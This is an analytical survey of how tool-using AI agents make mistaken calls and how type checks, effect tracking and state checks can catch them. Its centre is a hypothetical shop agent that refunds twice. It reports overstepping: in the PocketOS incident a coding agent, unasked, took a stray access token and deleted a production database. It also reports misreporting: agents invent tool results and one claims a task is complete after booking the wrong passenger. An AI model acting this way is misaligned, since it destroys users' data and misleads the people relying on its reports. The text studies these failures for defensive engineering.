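Each call is valid on its own and would be correct in other circumstances. An amount of 2500 would be right for a $2,500 order, and a separate refund would be right if the cancellation didn't include one. None of the tools raises an error, so the agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through.

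If the agent converts the cents to dollars but doesn't know about the automatic refund, it sends 25 and the customer still receives $50. If it knows about the automatic refund, it has no reason to call `refund_payment`, so the confusion over units does no harm. Someone investigating the $2,525 would probably notice the factor of a hundred first, but fixing only that would leave the shop refunding customers twice whenever the agent handled a cancellation this way.

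The run combines two ways in which tools can interact badly. The table adds two more, again with invented examples.

| Mechanism | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| A value changes meaning between tools | `find_order` returns cents, but `refund_payment` takes dollars. |
| One tool has already done part of another's work | `cancel_order` has paid the refund before the agent calls `refund_payment`. |
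| One tool changes the state on which another depends | `transfer_funds` empties the account that pays for refunds, so the next refund fails. |
| Two environments share a resource | The test copy of the shop uses the live payment account, so a test refund sends real money. |

### When a value changes meaning between tools

*ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes a mistake much like the shop's. A user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB, the Chinese currency. The agent called `set_budget_limit` with 20000, but the tool takes dollars, so the limit was seven times the correct value of 2857.14. The agent then rechecked the tool's parameters, found the mistake and corrected it before going on to the user's next request. If the mistake had been in a payment, the agent might not have been able to get the money back.

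Identifiers can also change meaning between tools. The shop's order numbers and a courier's parcel numbers may both be plain text such as "1042". If an agent passes a parcel number to `cancel_order`, it gets a harmless error when no order has that number, but cancels a stranger's order when one does.

Labels with similar meanings cause the same trouble. In an example from *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, an agent had to find the value of `auth_status`. It found that `order_status` was "refunded" and answered with a status of that kind instead of continuing. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, describes calls that link a help article to a record in the wrong way, for instance as a suggested solution instead of an applied one. The database accepts the call, but the record now has the wrong meaning for whoever uses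 it next.

A tool can also return a well-formed result that doesn't match the request. *SHIELDA* (2025), a system for handling errors in agents' work, calls this an "API semantic mismatch". Its example is a search for medical papers from 2020 that returned papers from 2024 because the tool misinterpreted the date filter.

One wrong value in a tool call can make an agent fail the whole task. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested this by changing one argument in an agent's first call to a wrong value that still fitted the schema. Among tasks where the altered run executed at least one call and every call passed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents answered 277 of these tasks correctly without the change, and got 186 of those wrong with it. Across the whole experiment, 286 runs went from correct to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated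 the call with the right argument.

### Do agents notice a plausible wrong value?

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong values that come from the tools themselves. In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A profile tool used to report the user's interest as "local sports", but after an update it reports "blockchain". The new label is a valid output, so nothing signals a problem.

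They built their test from nine e-commerce workflows that a company was already running:

1. They recorded a correct run of a workflow and picked a value that later steps depended on.
2. They made three versions of the run up to that point. One kept the correct value, one had a plausible wrong value, and one had a visible failure, such as an error message.
3. They gave each version to a model, which could call any of the workflow's tools before answering.

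This produced 167 sets of three. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted all of them. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. A model "noticed" a problem if it pointed out something wrong and took a step to deal with it.

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Problem noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The correct value | 71.6–82.7% | |
| A visible failure | 50.7–56.4% | 46.8–59.4% |
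| A plausible wrong value | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

Every model did worse with a plausible wrong value than with a visible failure. The test was lenient, because repeating the same request to the source tool would return the correct value, but models called that tool again in only 147 of a possible 1,670 runs with a wrong value.

When a model noticed a problem, it solved 65.5% of the tasks if it called the source tool again and 38.7% if it didn't. Some models recovered usable evidence and then lost it, for example by replacing a retrieved topic with one they had made up. Zhang and colleagues also told three models to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and checked more often, but they solved few additional tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no additional tasks.

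Models did worst when a category was too broad or too narrow, noticing the error in 9.9% of runs and solving 14.0% of the tasks. They noticed wrong numbers more often, in 34.2% of runs, but solved only 22.4% of the tasks. Some wrong values don't change the outcome. For example, if a rule applies to anyone who watches for more than 60 seconds, an average of 77 seconds leads to the same decision as the correct 64. An AI model that reviewed the cases judged that 146 of the 167 wrong values would change the business result.

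The shop's agent has a different problem from the models in this test. If it calls `find_order` again, it gets 2500 again, because that value is correct. It would have to compare the two tools' descriptions, which state the units, and convert the amount.

### Results that agents ignore or invent

A sequence of tool calls can fail because the agent trusts a wrong result, or because it receives the right result and doesn't use it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often the second failure happens, using 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

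In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool to answer. The mock tool returned a value, such as an unexpected share price, chosen to conflict with what a model might remember. A model that gave the remembered figure had therefore ignored the tool. The other 250 tasks offered tools but didn't require them. A rule-based program and two AI models labeled each run, and the majority label was used. The table gives the results of 19 models on the 750 tasks.

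| Outcome | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Called the tool and used the result | 47.32% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 86.33% (Grok 4.3) |
| Never made a valid call | 11.80% (Grok 4.3) | 28.53% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Called the tool but ignored the result | 0.67% (Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B) | 30.43% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Called the tool but added invented data | 0.13% (four models) | 2.42% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |

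Apart from the two Llama 3.1 models, no model ignored a result in more than 5.48% of tasks. These rates include tasks in which the model never called a tool. When Llama 3.1 8B called a tool, it ignored the result about 38% of the time.

These errors accumulate just as wrong choices of tool do. An agent with an independent 5% chance of ignoring each result would ignore at least one in 40% of ten-step tasks. That estimate is probably too high for the shop, because a model has no remembered price for a customer's order that it could use instead of the one from `find_order`. Soni found differences between subjects that fit this explanation. By the rule-based program's labels, and excluding the Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity.

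ToolFailBench ends each task after one round of tool use, so it doesn't measure what happens when an ignored or invented value goes into another call, a limitation Soni acknowledges. Its rates apply only to that single round. Over a series of calls, the error could be larger, or the agent might catch it at a later step.

### When one call changes what the next one does

The shop's second refund happens because `cancel_order` did more than the agent expected. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around tools that affect one another in this way. It simulates seven applications, including a shop, an airline and a stock exchange, with over 150 interdependent tools. Another 150 or so tools, such as unit converters, work independently.

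In the airline application, `cancel_booking` also refunds 95% of the fare, so a user who cancels a $1,000 ticket gets $950 back. An agent that requests a refund separately, or counts on the full $1,000 for a new ticket, has misunderstood what the cancellation did. The airline's documentation mentions the refund, unlike the shop's description of `cancel_order`.

An agent may also duplicate work that is already done. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* reports that when an agent fails to update a database record, it may create a new one instead, leaving two records where the user wanted one.

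ComplexMCP has 47 hand-written tasks, the hardest of which need more than 30 different tools and 60 calls. A program compares the applications' data after each run with the data that a correct run would leave. It uses two measures:

R_c = M / T and R_b = M_b / T

T is the number of items that should change, M is the number the agent changed correctly, and M_b is the number of items it changed but should have left alone. R_c is the completion rate and R_b is the misbehaving rate. A run succeeds only if R_c is 1 and R_b is 0. This scoring can catch an unwanted side effect that a check of the agent's final answer would miss.

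The table shows the four most successful models and GPT-5.1, along with three human volunteers who used the same tools and instructions.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Completion rate | Misbehaving rate | Valid calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 9.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6% | 72.1% | 10.9% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 7.4% | 9.1 |
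| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4% | 2.6 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 10.1 |

Many of the models' failures were near misses. Gemini 3 Flash made most of the required changes but got everything right in only about half the tasks. It made as many valid calls as the volunteers, so its lower success rate was not simply due to making fewer valid calls.

GPT-5.1 changed little that it shouldn't have, but it often gave up early. In one task it tried to like a friend's post, got a network error and stopped. It could have called another tool to speed up the network and then tried again. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

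### Agents that assume a clean slate

The most widespread failure Li and colleagues found was what they call the "clean-slate" bias, in which an agent assumes that an application starts out empty or in its default state. In their example, the user's shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the items the user wants and calls `checkout_all`, which buys everything in the cart. It never calls `get_cart_summary`, which would have shown the banana.

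A longer run by Gemini 3 Flash shows why it matters whether a tool refuses a mistaken call. The user, Bobby Shaw, asked the agent to sell all his shares, make another trade, send him a news link and book a flight. The stock application requires the user's password separately for each trade. The agent tried each of the first three sales without the password, was refused, asked for the password and tried again. It asked for the password before trying the fourth trade.

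The airline application offered no such correction. Its only saved passenger was Carl Lee, so the agent booked the flight for him. But the user had mentioned that a friend would be picking him up at the airport, which implied that the user was the traveler. The agent made 69 of the 74 required changes and one wrong one, and reported that everything was done.

Li and colleagues attribute such mistakes to overconfidence. The logs show that agents skipped the checks, but not why. An agent might have assumed that the cart was empty, or failed to consider that `checkout_all` would buy the older items too. Agents make similar mistakes in files when they use line numbers that an earlier edit has made out of date.

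Dependencies between tools also make it harder to shorten a tool list safely. Li and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant tools given to four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did markedly worse once the list exceeded 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 both did worse when the researchers replaced the full list with search results.

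| Tools the model could see | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 closest matches to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| The 60 closest matches | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Whatever the model searched for during the task | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| All of the tools | 55.3% | 41.8% |

The search probably left out tools that have to run first, like the keyword lists in Babu and Iyer's test. Sending a message in ComplexMCP can require the agent to speed up the network, look up the recipient's identifier, lift a block and ask for extra privileges, but a user who asks the agent to message a friend mentions none of these steps.

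### The PocketOS deletion

Software companies usually keep at least two copies of a system: production, which customers use, and staging, where developers test changes. The separation protects customers only if nothing done in staging can affect production. In April 2026, a coding agent working in staging deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations.

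Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at the cloud provider Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The deletion took nine seconds.

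Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides agree on the command and that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but they differ on other points.

| Question | Crane's account | Railway's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the token delete the volume? | He had created it to manage web domains, and Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. | The token had access to the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway had not made the choice obvious. |
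| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it. The latest one he could recover was three months old. | The deletion made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate backups for disasters. |
| Did the company lose its data? | He had restored the old backup, which left significant gaps. | Railway recovered the database, and the customer has all its data. |

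Crane wrote before the recovery, which explains the last difference. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* later reported that both he and Railway said the data had been restored. But for more than a day, PocketOS's customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their reservations.

Some press reports changed important details. LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue* reported that the agent had deleted "shared" storage, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says that staging and production used the same volume, and Abdelwahab calls the deleted volume "a production volume". The two environments clearly shared the token, which let an agent working in one delete data in the other. Railway's delayed deletion did not apply to the type of request the agent made, but Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their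 data*, wrote that the agent "bypassed" it, which could suggest that the agent evaded a safeguard.

Railway's website kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but a deletion through its programming interface was immediate and permanent. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on April 13, though an agent may not have made that request. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained the difference to the customer and pointed out that the documentation for `volumeDelete` warned of permanent deletion. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now applied to deletions made either way.

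The PocketOS agent sent the deletion request with `curl`, a general command for communicating with web services, rather than with a dedicated tool for deleting volumes. An accurate description of `curl` would have contained no warning about Railway's volumes, tokens or backups.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The most widely repeated explanation of the deletion came from the agent. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared between environments. It also listed the rules it had broken.

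If the agent's explanation is accurate, the agent knew that it was deleting something but was wrong about what the deletion would affect, which would not be a category mistake. But the explanation is weak evidence for what caused the deletion, because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question that assumed it had done something wrong. By then, the conversation probably contained the rules, the command and the outcome. A model could write a plausible confession from those alone, whatever had led to the command.

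Models also make false statements about their own tool use. Soni describes two small models that answered as if they were quoting a tool when the log contained no valid call, although a software fault may have hidden some of one model's calls. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested what agents report after a tool fails and found that they invented details at rates from 0.8% to 28.3%, depending on the setting. Most benchmarks would not reveal this problem because, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out, they give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score if both lead to a wrong answer. These studies cover what agents say a tool did or returned. They don't test whether agents can explain why they acted, which is harder to check.

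Parts of the PocketOS explanation have independent support. Crane confirms that he didn't ask for the deletion, and Railway confirms that the volume belonged to production. Neither confirms the guess about staging, and at least three possibilities fit the known facts. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one. It may have known which volume it was and expected the deletion to affect only staging. Or it may never have considered the environment at all.

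The best evidence would be what the agent wrote and did before the call, especially whether it listed the volumes and saw which environment each belonged to. Crane published the command and the later explanation, but not that part of the log.

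## Which mistaken calls can a type check reject?

In the shop run, the agent passed an amount in cents to a tool that takes dollars, and it refunded an order that the cancellation had already refunded. Programmers have long used types to prevent the first kind of mistake. A type labels the kind of a value, such as text, a number or an order identifier. Before a call runs, a type check compares the values in it with the types the tool accepts. The check needs no information about the shop's current orders or payments, but it can only catch mistakes that the types are detailed enough to reveal.

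| What the types record | A mistaken call they reject | A mistaken call they let through |
|---|---|---|
| The form of each input | A refund with no amount | A refund of 2500 dollars for a $25 order |
| What each value stands for | A refund with the amount in cents | A second refund of $25 for the same order |
| What each tool may change | A refund by an agent that may only look up orders | A refund for the wrong customer's order |

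### What a schema can check

The parameter schema provides the weakest of these checks. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) notes that common tool-calling software already enforces the type of each input and any list of allowed values the developer supplies. The software can validate a finished call and return an error if it doesn't fit the schema. It can also constrain the model's output as the model writes, excluding any next word or symbol that would break the schema, so that the model never produces a malformed call.

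The difference between validating a call and constraining the model's output matters when the model lacks a value it needs. If a customer hasn't given an order number, a model may leave the field empty, and the validation error gives the agent a reason to ask. Under constrained output, a model that has begun the call must put something in the field. An invented order number in the right format passes the type check, so constrained output can replace a validation error with a mistake that goes unnoticed.

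Chethan describes a mistaken call on a simulated production line. A user asked an agent about quality problems at the bonding station, and the agent queried `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The tool accepted any text, so the query ran and found no records, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In fact, the bonding station had the most quality reports on the line that week.

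Chethan then replaced the free text with a list of existing identifiers. In a test of 72 calls by Qwen3-32B across six industries, the share of invented identifiers fell from 43% to 0%. The method almost guarantees this result, since the list contains no invented identifiers. An agent could still pick `S3`, the riveting station, and get a plausible answer about the wrong machine. A fixed list also suits a factory with six stations better than a shop that receives new orders every hour.

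A schema check doesn't help against structural alignment, the bias toward tools whose inputs fit the request. If a customer asks for a refund and gives an account and an amount, a call to `transfer_funds` satisfies the schema even though it is the wrong tool. A closer fit makes the model more likely to make the wrong call and the schema less likely to reject it.

Many developers don't fully use even these checks. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* found 5,017 constraints that programs place on their calls to models. Only 284 check that a reply has the right type, and programs request structured output only 59 times. One investment-analysis system prompts the model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

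Rejecting a call doesn't ensure that the agent will correct it. In one run from *PlanBench-XL*, the agent kept calling tools with values of the wrong type until it ran out of steps. It did no damage, but it never finished the task.

### Separate types for cents and dollars

A computer can store cents and dollars as the same kind of number, but a programmer can give them separate types. If `find_order` returns `Cents` and `refund_payment` takes `Dollars`, the compiler (the program that checks code and prepares it to run) rejects code that passes the result of one directly to the other. The code has to convert 2500 cents to 25 dollars first. Separate types for order numbers and parcel numbers would also stop an agent from cancelling a stranger's order by using a parcel number as an order number.

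Models sometimes confuse one kind of identifier with another. *World of Workflows* (2026), an enterprise software benchmark, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on predicting the next tool call in a task. In 73.5% of the cases where they got a user's identifier wrong, they supplied the username instead of the system's internal code. Similarly, in 91.2% of the cases where they got an incident's identifier wrong, they supplied the incident number instead of the internal code. A type check could catch these mistakes if the two values had separate types, but not if the schema declares both as text.

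However, the usual tool-call loop loses the type between calls. `find_order` returns text containing 2500, the model copies the number into a new request, and the software receives it without its type. The shop could require a unit with every amount, but a model that misreads 2500 as dollars will probably label it "dollars". For the check to be reliable, the software has to pass the value and its type from one tool to the next without the model rewriting them.

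One solution is for the agent to write a short program that passes results directly between tools. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, do this in Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system. In their main example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves an entry accepts only the type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create a value of that type. The agent can write code to sort and filter the entries, but a program that saves an entry the agent made up won't compile.

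The shop could use the same technique to make `refund_payment` accept only amounts that came from `find_order` and went through a converter. The agent could then no longer type in 2500 itself. But unless the shop added another way to create an amount, the agent also couldn't refund $10 for a damaged item, because no tool returns that amount.

A type can also include a condition. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of a "refinement type" for integers between 0 and 255. The compiler rejects any use of a number as this type unless the program has established that the number is in that range. A $500 refund limit would have stopped the $2,500 payment, but it would also block a correct refund for a $2,500 order and allow a $50 refund for a $25 one. Limiting each refund to the price of its order would work better, but the price is unknown until the program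 runs, so the compiler can only check that the program includes the comparison.

A type check also needs precise types, which most web services don't provide because they describe their identifiers as plain text. *Type-Directed Program Synthesis for RESTful APIs* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that infers more precise types for a web service and uses them to search for programs that combine its functions. The system found correct programs for 29 tasks, and for 23 of those tasks the correct program was among its top ten suggestions. The inferred types were therefore accurate enough to guide the search, but this doesn't show how many mistaken calls they would catch.

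### Types that record what a tool changes

If the shop's agent converts the cents correctly, separate money types accept its second refund, because $25 is a perfectly good amount in dollars. To detect the duplicate, the type of `cancel_order` has to include the refund as well as the input and the result. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, present a programming language with types of this kind. In its notation, the type could look like this:

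`cancel_order(id: OrderId) → Confirmation ![Order.cancel, Payment.refund]`

The part after the exclamation mark lists the outside operations that the tool may request. Tan and colleagues were responding partly to real incidents that ordinary types cannot reveal. In one, a coding agent given a read-only review of some changes also generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository. Checking the repository's files would not have exposed this, because they were unchanged.

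In ETAS, a developer can write rules about which operations a program may request and in what order. For example, a rule can let a reviewing agent read files but not request writes, or require a program to request approval before it applies a change. The compiler works out the possible sequences of requests and rejects a program that breaks a rule. When it can't determine the sequence in advance, it adds a monitor that checks requests as the program runs and blocks any that would break a rule. The rules also apply in a dry run, because ETAS records a request for a write even when the write doesn't happen.

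Tan and colleagues' rules are general enough to allow at most one `Payment.refund` in a run, though they don't discuss refunds. The compiler could then reject a fixed workflow that always calls `cancel_order` and then `refund_payment`. If an agent chose its calls during the run, the monitor would block the second refund. The rule would also block an agent that correctly refunded two different orders, because ETAS tracks the kind of operation but not which order it applies to. Telling the two cases apart requires the shop's payment records, which a type check doesn't use.

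Coarser labels would miss the duplicate altogether. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool one of four labels: pure (it only computes a result from its inputs), read, write, or destructive (its changes cannot be undone). It calls a run "effect-safe" if it meets three conditions:

- The user confirmed every destructive call.
- The agent never repeated a write that has a further effect the second time.
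- The agent read the relevant state before every write.

The shop's agent calls `cancel_order` and `refund_payment` once each, so it doesn't repeat a write. Asking the customer to confirm might not help either, since they did request a refund and may not know that one has already gone out.

In *CAREFUL-Bench*, the same researchers (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) later looked for a more reliable way to label tools than reading their descriptions. They ran each of the 128 functions in the BFCL benchmark's simulated services and compared the data before and after. They counted a function as a write if any successful call changed the data, and the comparison also showed which data changed. For instance, `cancel_booking` removed a booking and changed an account balance, much as the shop's `cancel_order` does. None of the 128 descriptions given to the model stated that a call deletes, sends or pays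 for anything.

The comparison cannot determine which functions count as destructive. Two people and two AI models labeled the functions independently, and all four agreed on only 38 of the 49 that change something. For example, the models counted overwriting a file as deleting data, but the people didn't. The method also requires a simulator whose data the researchers can inspect in full, which a real payment company is unlikely to provide.

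Showing a model the effect labels is no substitute for enforcing them. Kovalenko and Redchych added the labels to the function descriptions for eight models, without instructions to use them, and found no measurable change in performance. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly in three models and rose in the other five.

Types can also limit which resources an agent reaches. A capability is a value that grants access to something, such as a folder or a network connection. Code cannot create a capability for itself. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the file-reading function takes a capability called a `Path` rather than the file's name as text. An agent that supplies the name of a password file as text gets a type error. If the agent starts from a valid `Path` and tries to reach something outside the permitted folder, the program stops it at run time instead.

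A capability limited to staging would have kept the PocketOS agent away from the production database, but only if the underlying token could not reach production. If a developer had wrapped Railway's account-wide token in a type called `StagingOnly`, the type check would have passed and the deletion would still have gone through.

### How LACUNA checks an action before it runs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built an agent around these ideas in the programming language Scala. A developer writes a program with a gap in it, for instance `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`, where `Int` means that the result must be a whole number. When the program reaches the gap, LACUNA does the following:

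1. It sends the model the task, the required type, the surrounding code, and a list of the variables available at that point with their types.
2. The model writes code to fill the gap. The code can call tools, which are ordinary functions, and can contain further gaps for the model to fill later.
3. The compiler checks the whole piece of code in its place in the program. Every name must exist, every value must fit the function that receives it, and the final result must have the required type.
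4. If the code passes, it runs. If any part fails, none of it runs, and LACUNA sends the compiler's errors to the model for another attempt, up to a set limit.

If the compiler rejects all of the model's code when any line has a type error, the code can't run partway and then fail on that error. In one example, a balance starts at 100. The model's first line subtracts 50, and its second returns the text "remaining: 50" where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects both lines because of the second, so the balance stays at 100. In a system that detects the wrong type only when it reaches the second line, the balance would already be 50. If the agent then retried with corrected code, it would subtract another 50, leaving a balance of 0.

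This protection covers only errors that the compiler finds. If a piece of code passes the check, issues a refund and then fails because another service is down, the refund has still happened. Rejecting a piece of code also doesn't reverse anything that earlier pieces did.

LACUNA can also use a Scala feature that records, in a value's type, which capabilities the value can reach. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies the same feature to a tool that consults a second language model. The tool receives no capabilities, so the agent cannot use it to send data elsewhere or cause other effects. Unless the developer turns on a stricter mode, code can still get around these controls by looking up functions by name while it runs or by launching an outside program such as `curl`, which the PocketOS agent used to delete the volume.

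### What LACUNA's test results show

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code before it ran. The agent needed 0.7 retries per question on average, and two-thirds of the questions needed none.

The 8.6% doesn't measure the share of mistakes that the type check caught, because nobody counted the mistakes in the code that passed. The agent answered only 27.1% of the questions correctly, so most wrong answers probably came from code with no type errors. Mistaken calls in this test could also do little harm, because the agent's two tools could only search for and read documents.

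The second test, τ²-bench, is closer to the shop, with 392 customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user and changes records. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of them. The benchmark's reference agent, which makes ordinary tool calls, solved 90.0% with the same model, or about 55 more tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's performance as on par with the reference agent's, but their own results don't support that.

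| Model | Agent | Retail tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ordinary tool calls | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | LACUNA | 58.8% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ordinary tool calls | 52.6% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | LACUNA | 43.9% | 29.1% |

Equal scores would have shown only that an agent can work under the type check without losing performance. They wouldn't have shown that the check prevented harmful calls, because the score counts solved tasks, not mistakes the compiler stopped. LACUNA's lower score doesn't prove that type checking hurts performance either, because one agent writes Scala programs while the other makes individual calls, and this difference could also explain the gap. Running LACUNA with the check turned off would help separate the two explanations.

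These models had trouble writing valid code. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's code, and the agent needed an average of 7.1 rewrites per task. The compiler rejected 3.2% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's code on retail tasks but 89% on telecom tasks, where the agent made no progress in most turns. Both models are small and inexpensive, and Zhao and colleagues expect stronger or specially trained ones to do better.

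### What λ_A proves about an agent

LACUNA checks the code for one action at a time. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, checks the design of an agent before anyone runs it. λ_A is a typed lambda calculus, a small mathematical language in which everything is a function. It describes an agent as a combination of model calls, tools, loops, memory and choices between branches. Its rule for connecting two steps is typical:

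If e₁ : τ₁ → τ₂ and e₂ : τ₂ → τ₃, then e₁ ≫ e₂ : τ₁ → τ₃

The first step, e₁, takes a value of type τ₁ and returns one of type τ₂. The second step, e₂, takes a value of type τ₂ and returns one of type τ₃, so running them in order turns a τ₁ into a τ₃. If the output type of e₁ doesn't match the input type of e₂, the combination isn't valid.

Liu proves three main results and verified the core of the theory with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs:

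- **Type safety:** A valid agent either returns a value of the promised type or stops at a check that the developer put there.
- **Termination:** A loop with a limit of n rounds ends after at most n rounds, provided that every model call and tool call in it ends.
- **Soundness of the checker:** Every error that Liu's checking program reports is a real defect according to the rules of the calculus.

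None of these results would prevent either of the shop's mistakes. Liu gives a single type, text, to everything that models and tools exchange. `find_order` and `refund_payment` therefore both turn text into text, and connecting them is valid whatever unit the number is in. The calculus doesn't track effects either, although Liu sketches how a later version could.

Liu ran the checker on 835 configuration files from GitHub that specify an agent's model, instructions and tools. The checker reported at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%). The most common errors were the lack of a tool for ending the agent's loop (483 cases) and missing instructions (282).

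Many of these agents probably work, because developers often put the missing parts in ordinary program code. CrewAI, the framework behind 441 of the configurations, ends its agents' loops in code that the checker didn't read. Liu found that 23 of 50 randomly sampled errors from other frameworks were false alarms. When the checker also read the accompanying Python code, 96% of the errors it still reported in that sample were genuine. In a larger sample of 175, the figure was 100%, though Liu judged the CrewAI cases from general knowledge of the framework without inspecting each file.

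The false alarms are consistent with the proof of soundness, because the proof covers the agent as the configuration file describes it, and that description was incomplete in 23 of the 50 cases.

### Mistakes that fit the types

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a receipt by email, and the agent sends it as a text message. If the email and text-message tools both take a contact and a message, the call passes the type check. Separate types for phone numbers and email addresses would catch an agent that gave a phone number to the email tool. They wouldn't catch one that looked up the customer's phone number and gave it to the text-message tool, because every value would have the type that tool expects. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that code can pass LACUNA's check and still call the wrong tool. The retry loop doesn't help, since it starts only when the compiler finds an error.

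The shop could add a rule that allows emails but not text messages for this task. That would stop the mistake, but someone has to derive the rule from the customer's request. If a model does this, it can misread the request at that step instead.

Types can also be wrong about the tool. A developer who wrote the type of `cancel_order` from its description would list the cancellation and leave out the refund. If the agent then called `refund_payment`, the program would pass a compiler check for at most one refund per run, even though it issued two. Such errors would probably be common, given how many inconsistent descriptions Shi and colleagues found. Deriving the types from the code would avoid many of them, but not those about effects inside a remote service, because those types can be only as accurate as what the provider discloses.

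## Can a call be checked against the current state before it runs?

The shop's payment records show whether a customer has already received a refund, which a type check can't detect. Software could read those records before `refund_payment` runs and block the call if the shop owes the customer nothing.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts verification by when it happens. Pre-execution verification checks a whole plan before any of it runs, runtime verification checks each action just before it runs, and post-hoc verification examines the log after the task ends. If the shop checked the agent's whole plan at the start, the records would show no refund, and paying $25 would look correct. The payment becomes a mistake only once `cancel_order` has run, so the check has to come between the two calls. This is runtime verification in the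 survey's terms, even though it happens before the call it checks.

### How StateMirror tests what a call assumes

StateMirror, the system that Shan and colleagues built for coding agents, looks for calls that rest on false assumptions about the files and software around them. They define the set of false assumptions as follows:

H(a, s) = { p | p ∈ φ(a), ψ(p, s) = false }

Here a is the proposed action and s is the state just before it runs. φ(a) is the set of conditions that the action takes for granted, and ψ(p, s) is a test of whether condition p is true in that state. If H contains anything, the call is faulty. StateMirror finds H in four steps:

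1. It converts the call to a standard form, whether the call is a shell command or a structured request. If a command runs a Python script, StateMirror reads the script too.
2. It extracts the assumptions. For example, `python reproduce.py`, run in the folder `/repo`, assumes that the folder exists and contains that file.
3. It tests each assumption with a read-only probe, such as looking for the file. It never runs the action or consults a language model.
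4. It reports the assumptions that are false, so that the agent can propose something else.

StateMirror skips an assumption if it can't determine the details from the text, and lets an assumption pass if the probe is inconclusive. It therefore tends to miss faults rather than raise false alarms.

### Most of the faults were missing files and modules

Shan and colleagues studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on real software problems. They confirmed such faults in 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or 7.9%. Most of the runs had failed, but the rate in the successful ones was not much lower, at 6.2%. The runs come from a collection published in 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

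| What the agent was wrong about | Example | Share of faulty calls |
|---|---|---|
| A file, folder or path | Running a script that isn't in the folder | 43.3% |
| A Python module or something in it | Importing `DVC` from a package that doesn't define it | 41.9% |
| A tool's inputs or the editor's state | Giving line numbers to a search tool that expects a file name | 14.7% |
| A software version | Running code that needs a different version | 0.04% |

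The first two rows contain 85% of the faults, and most of these are mistakes about the project rather than about a tool. The third row includes misunderstandings of tools. In one case, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the tool parsed 100 as the file name.

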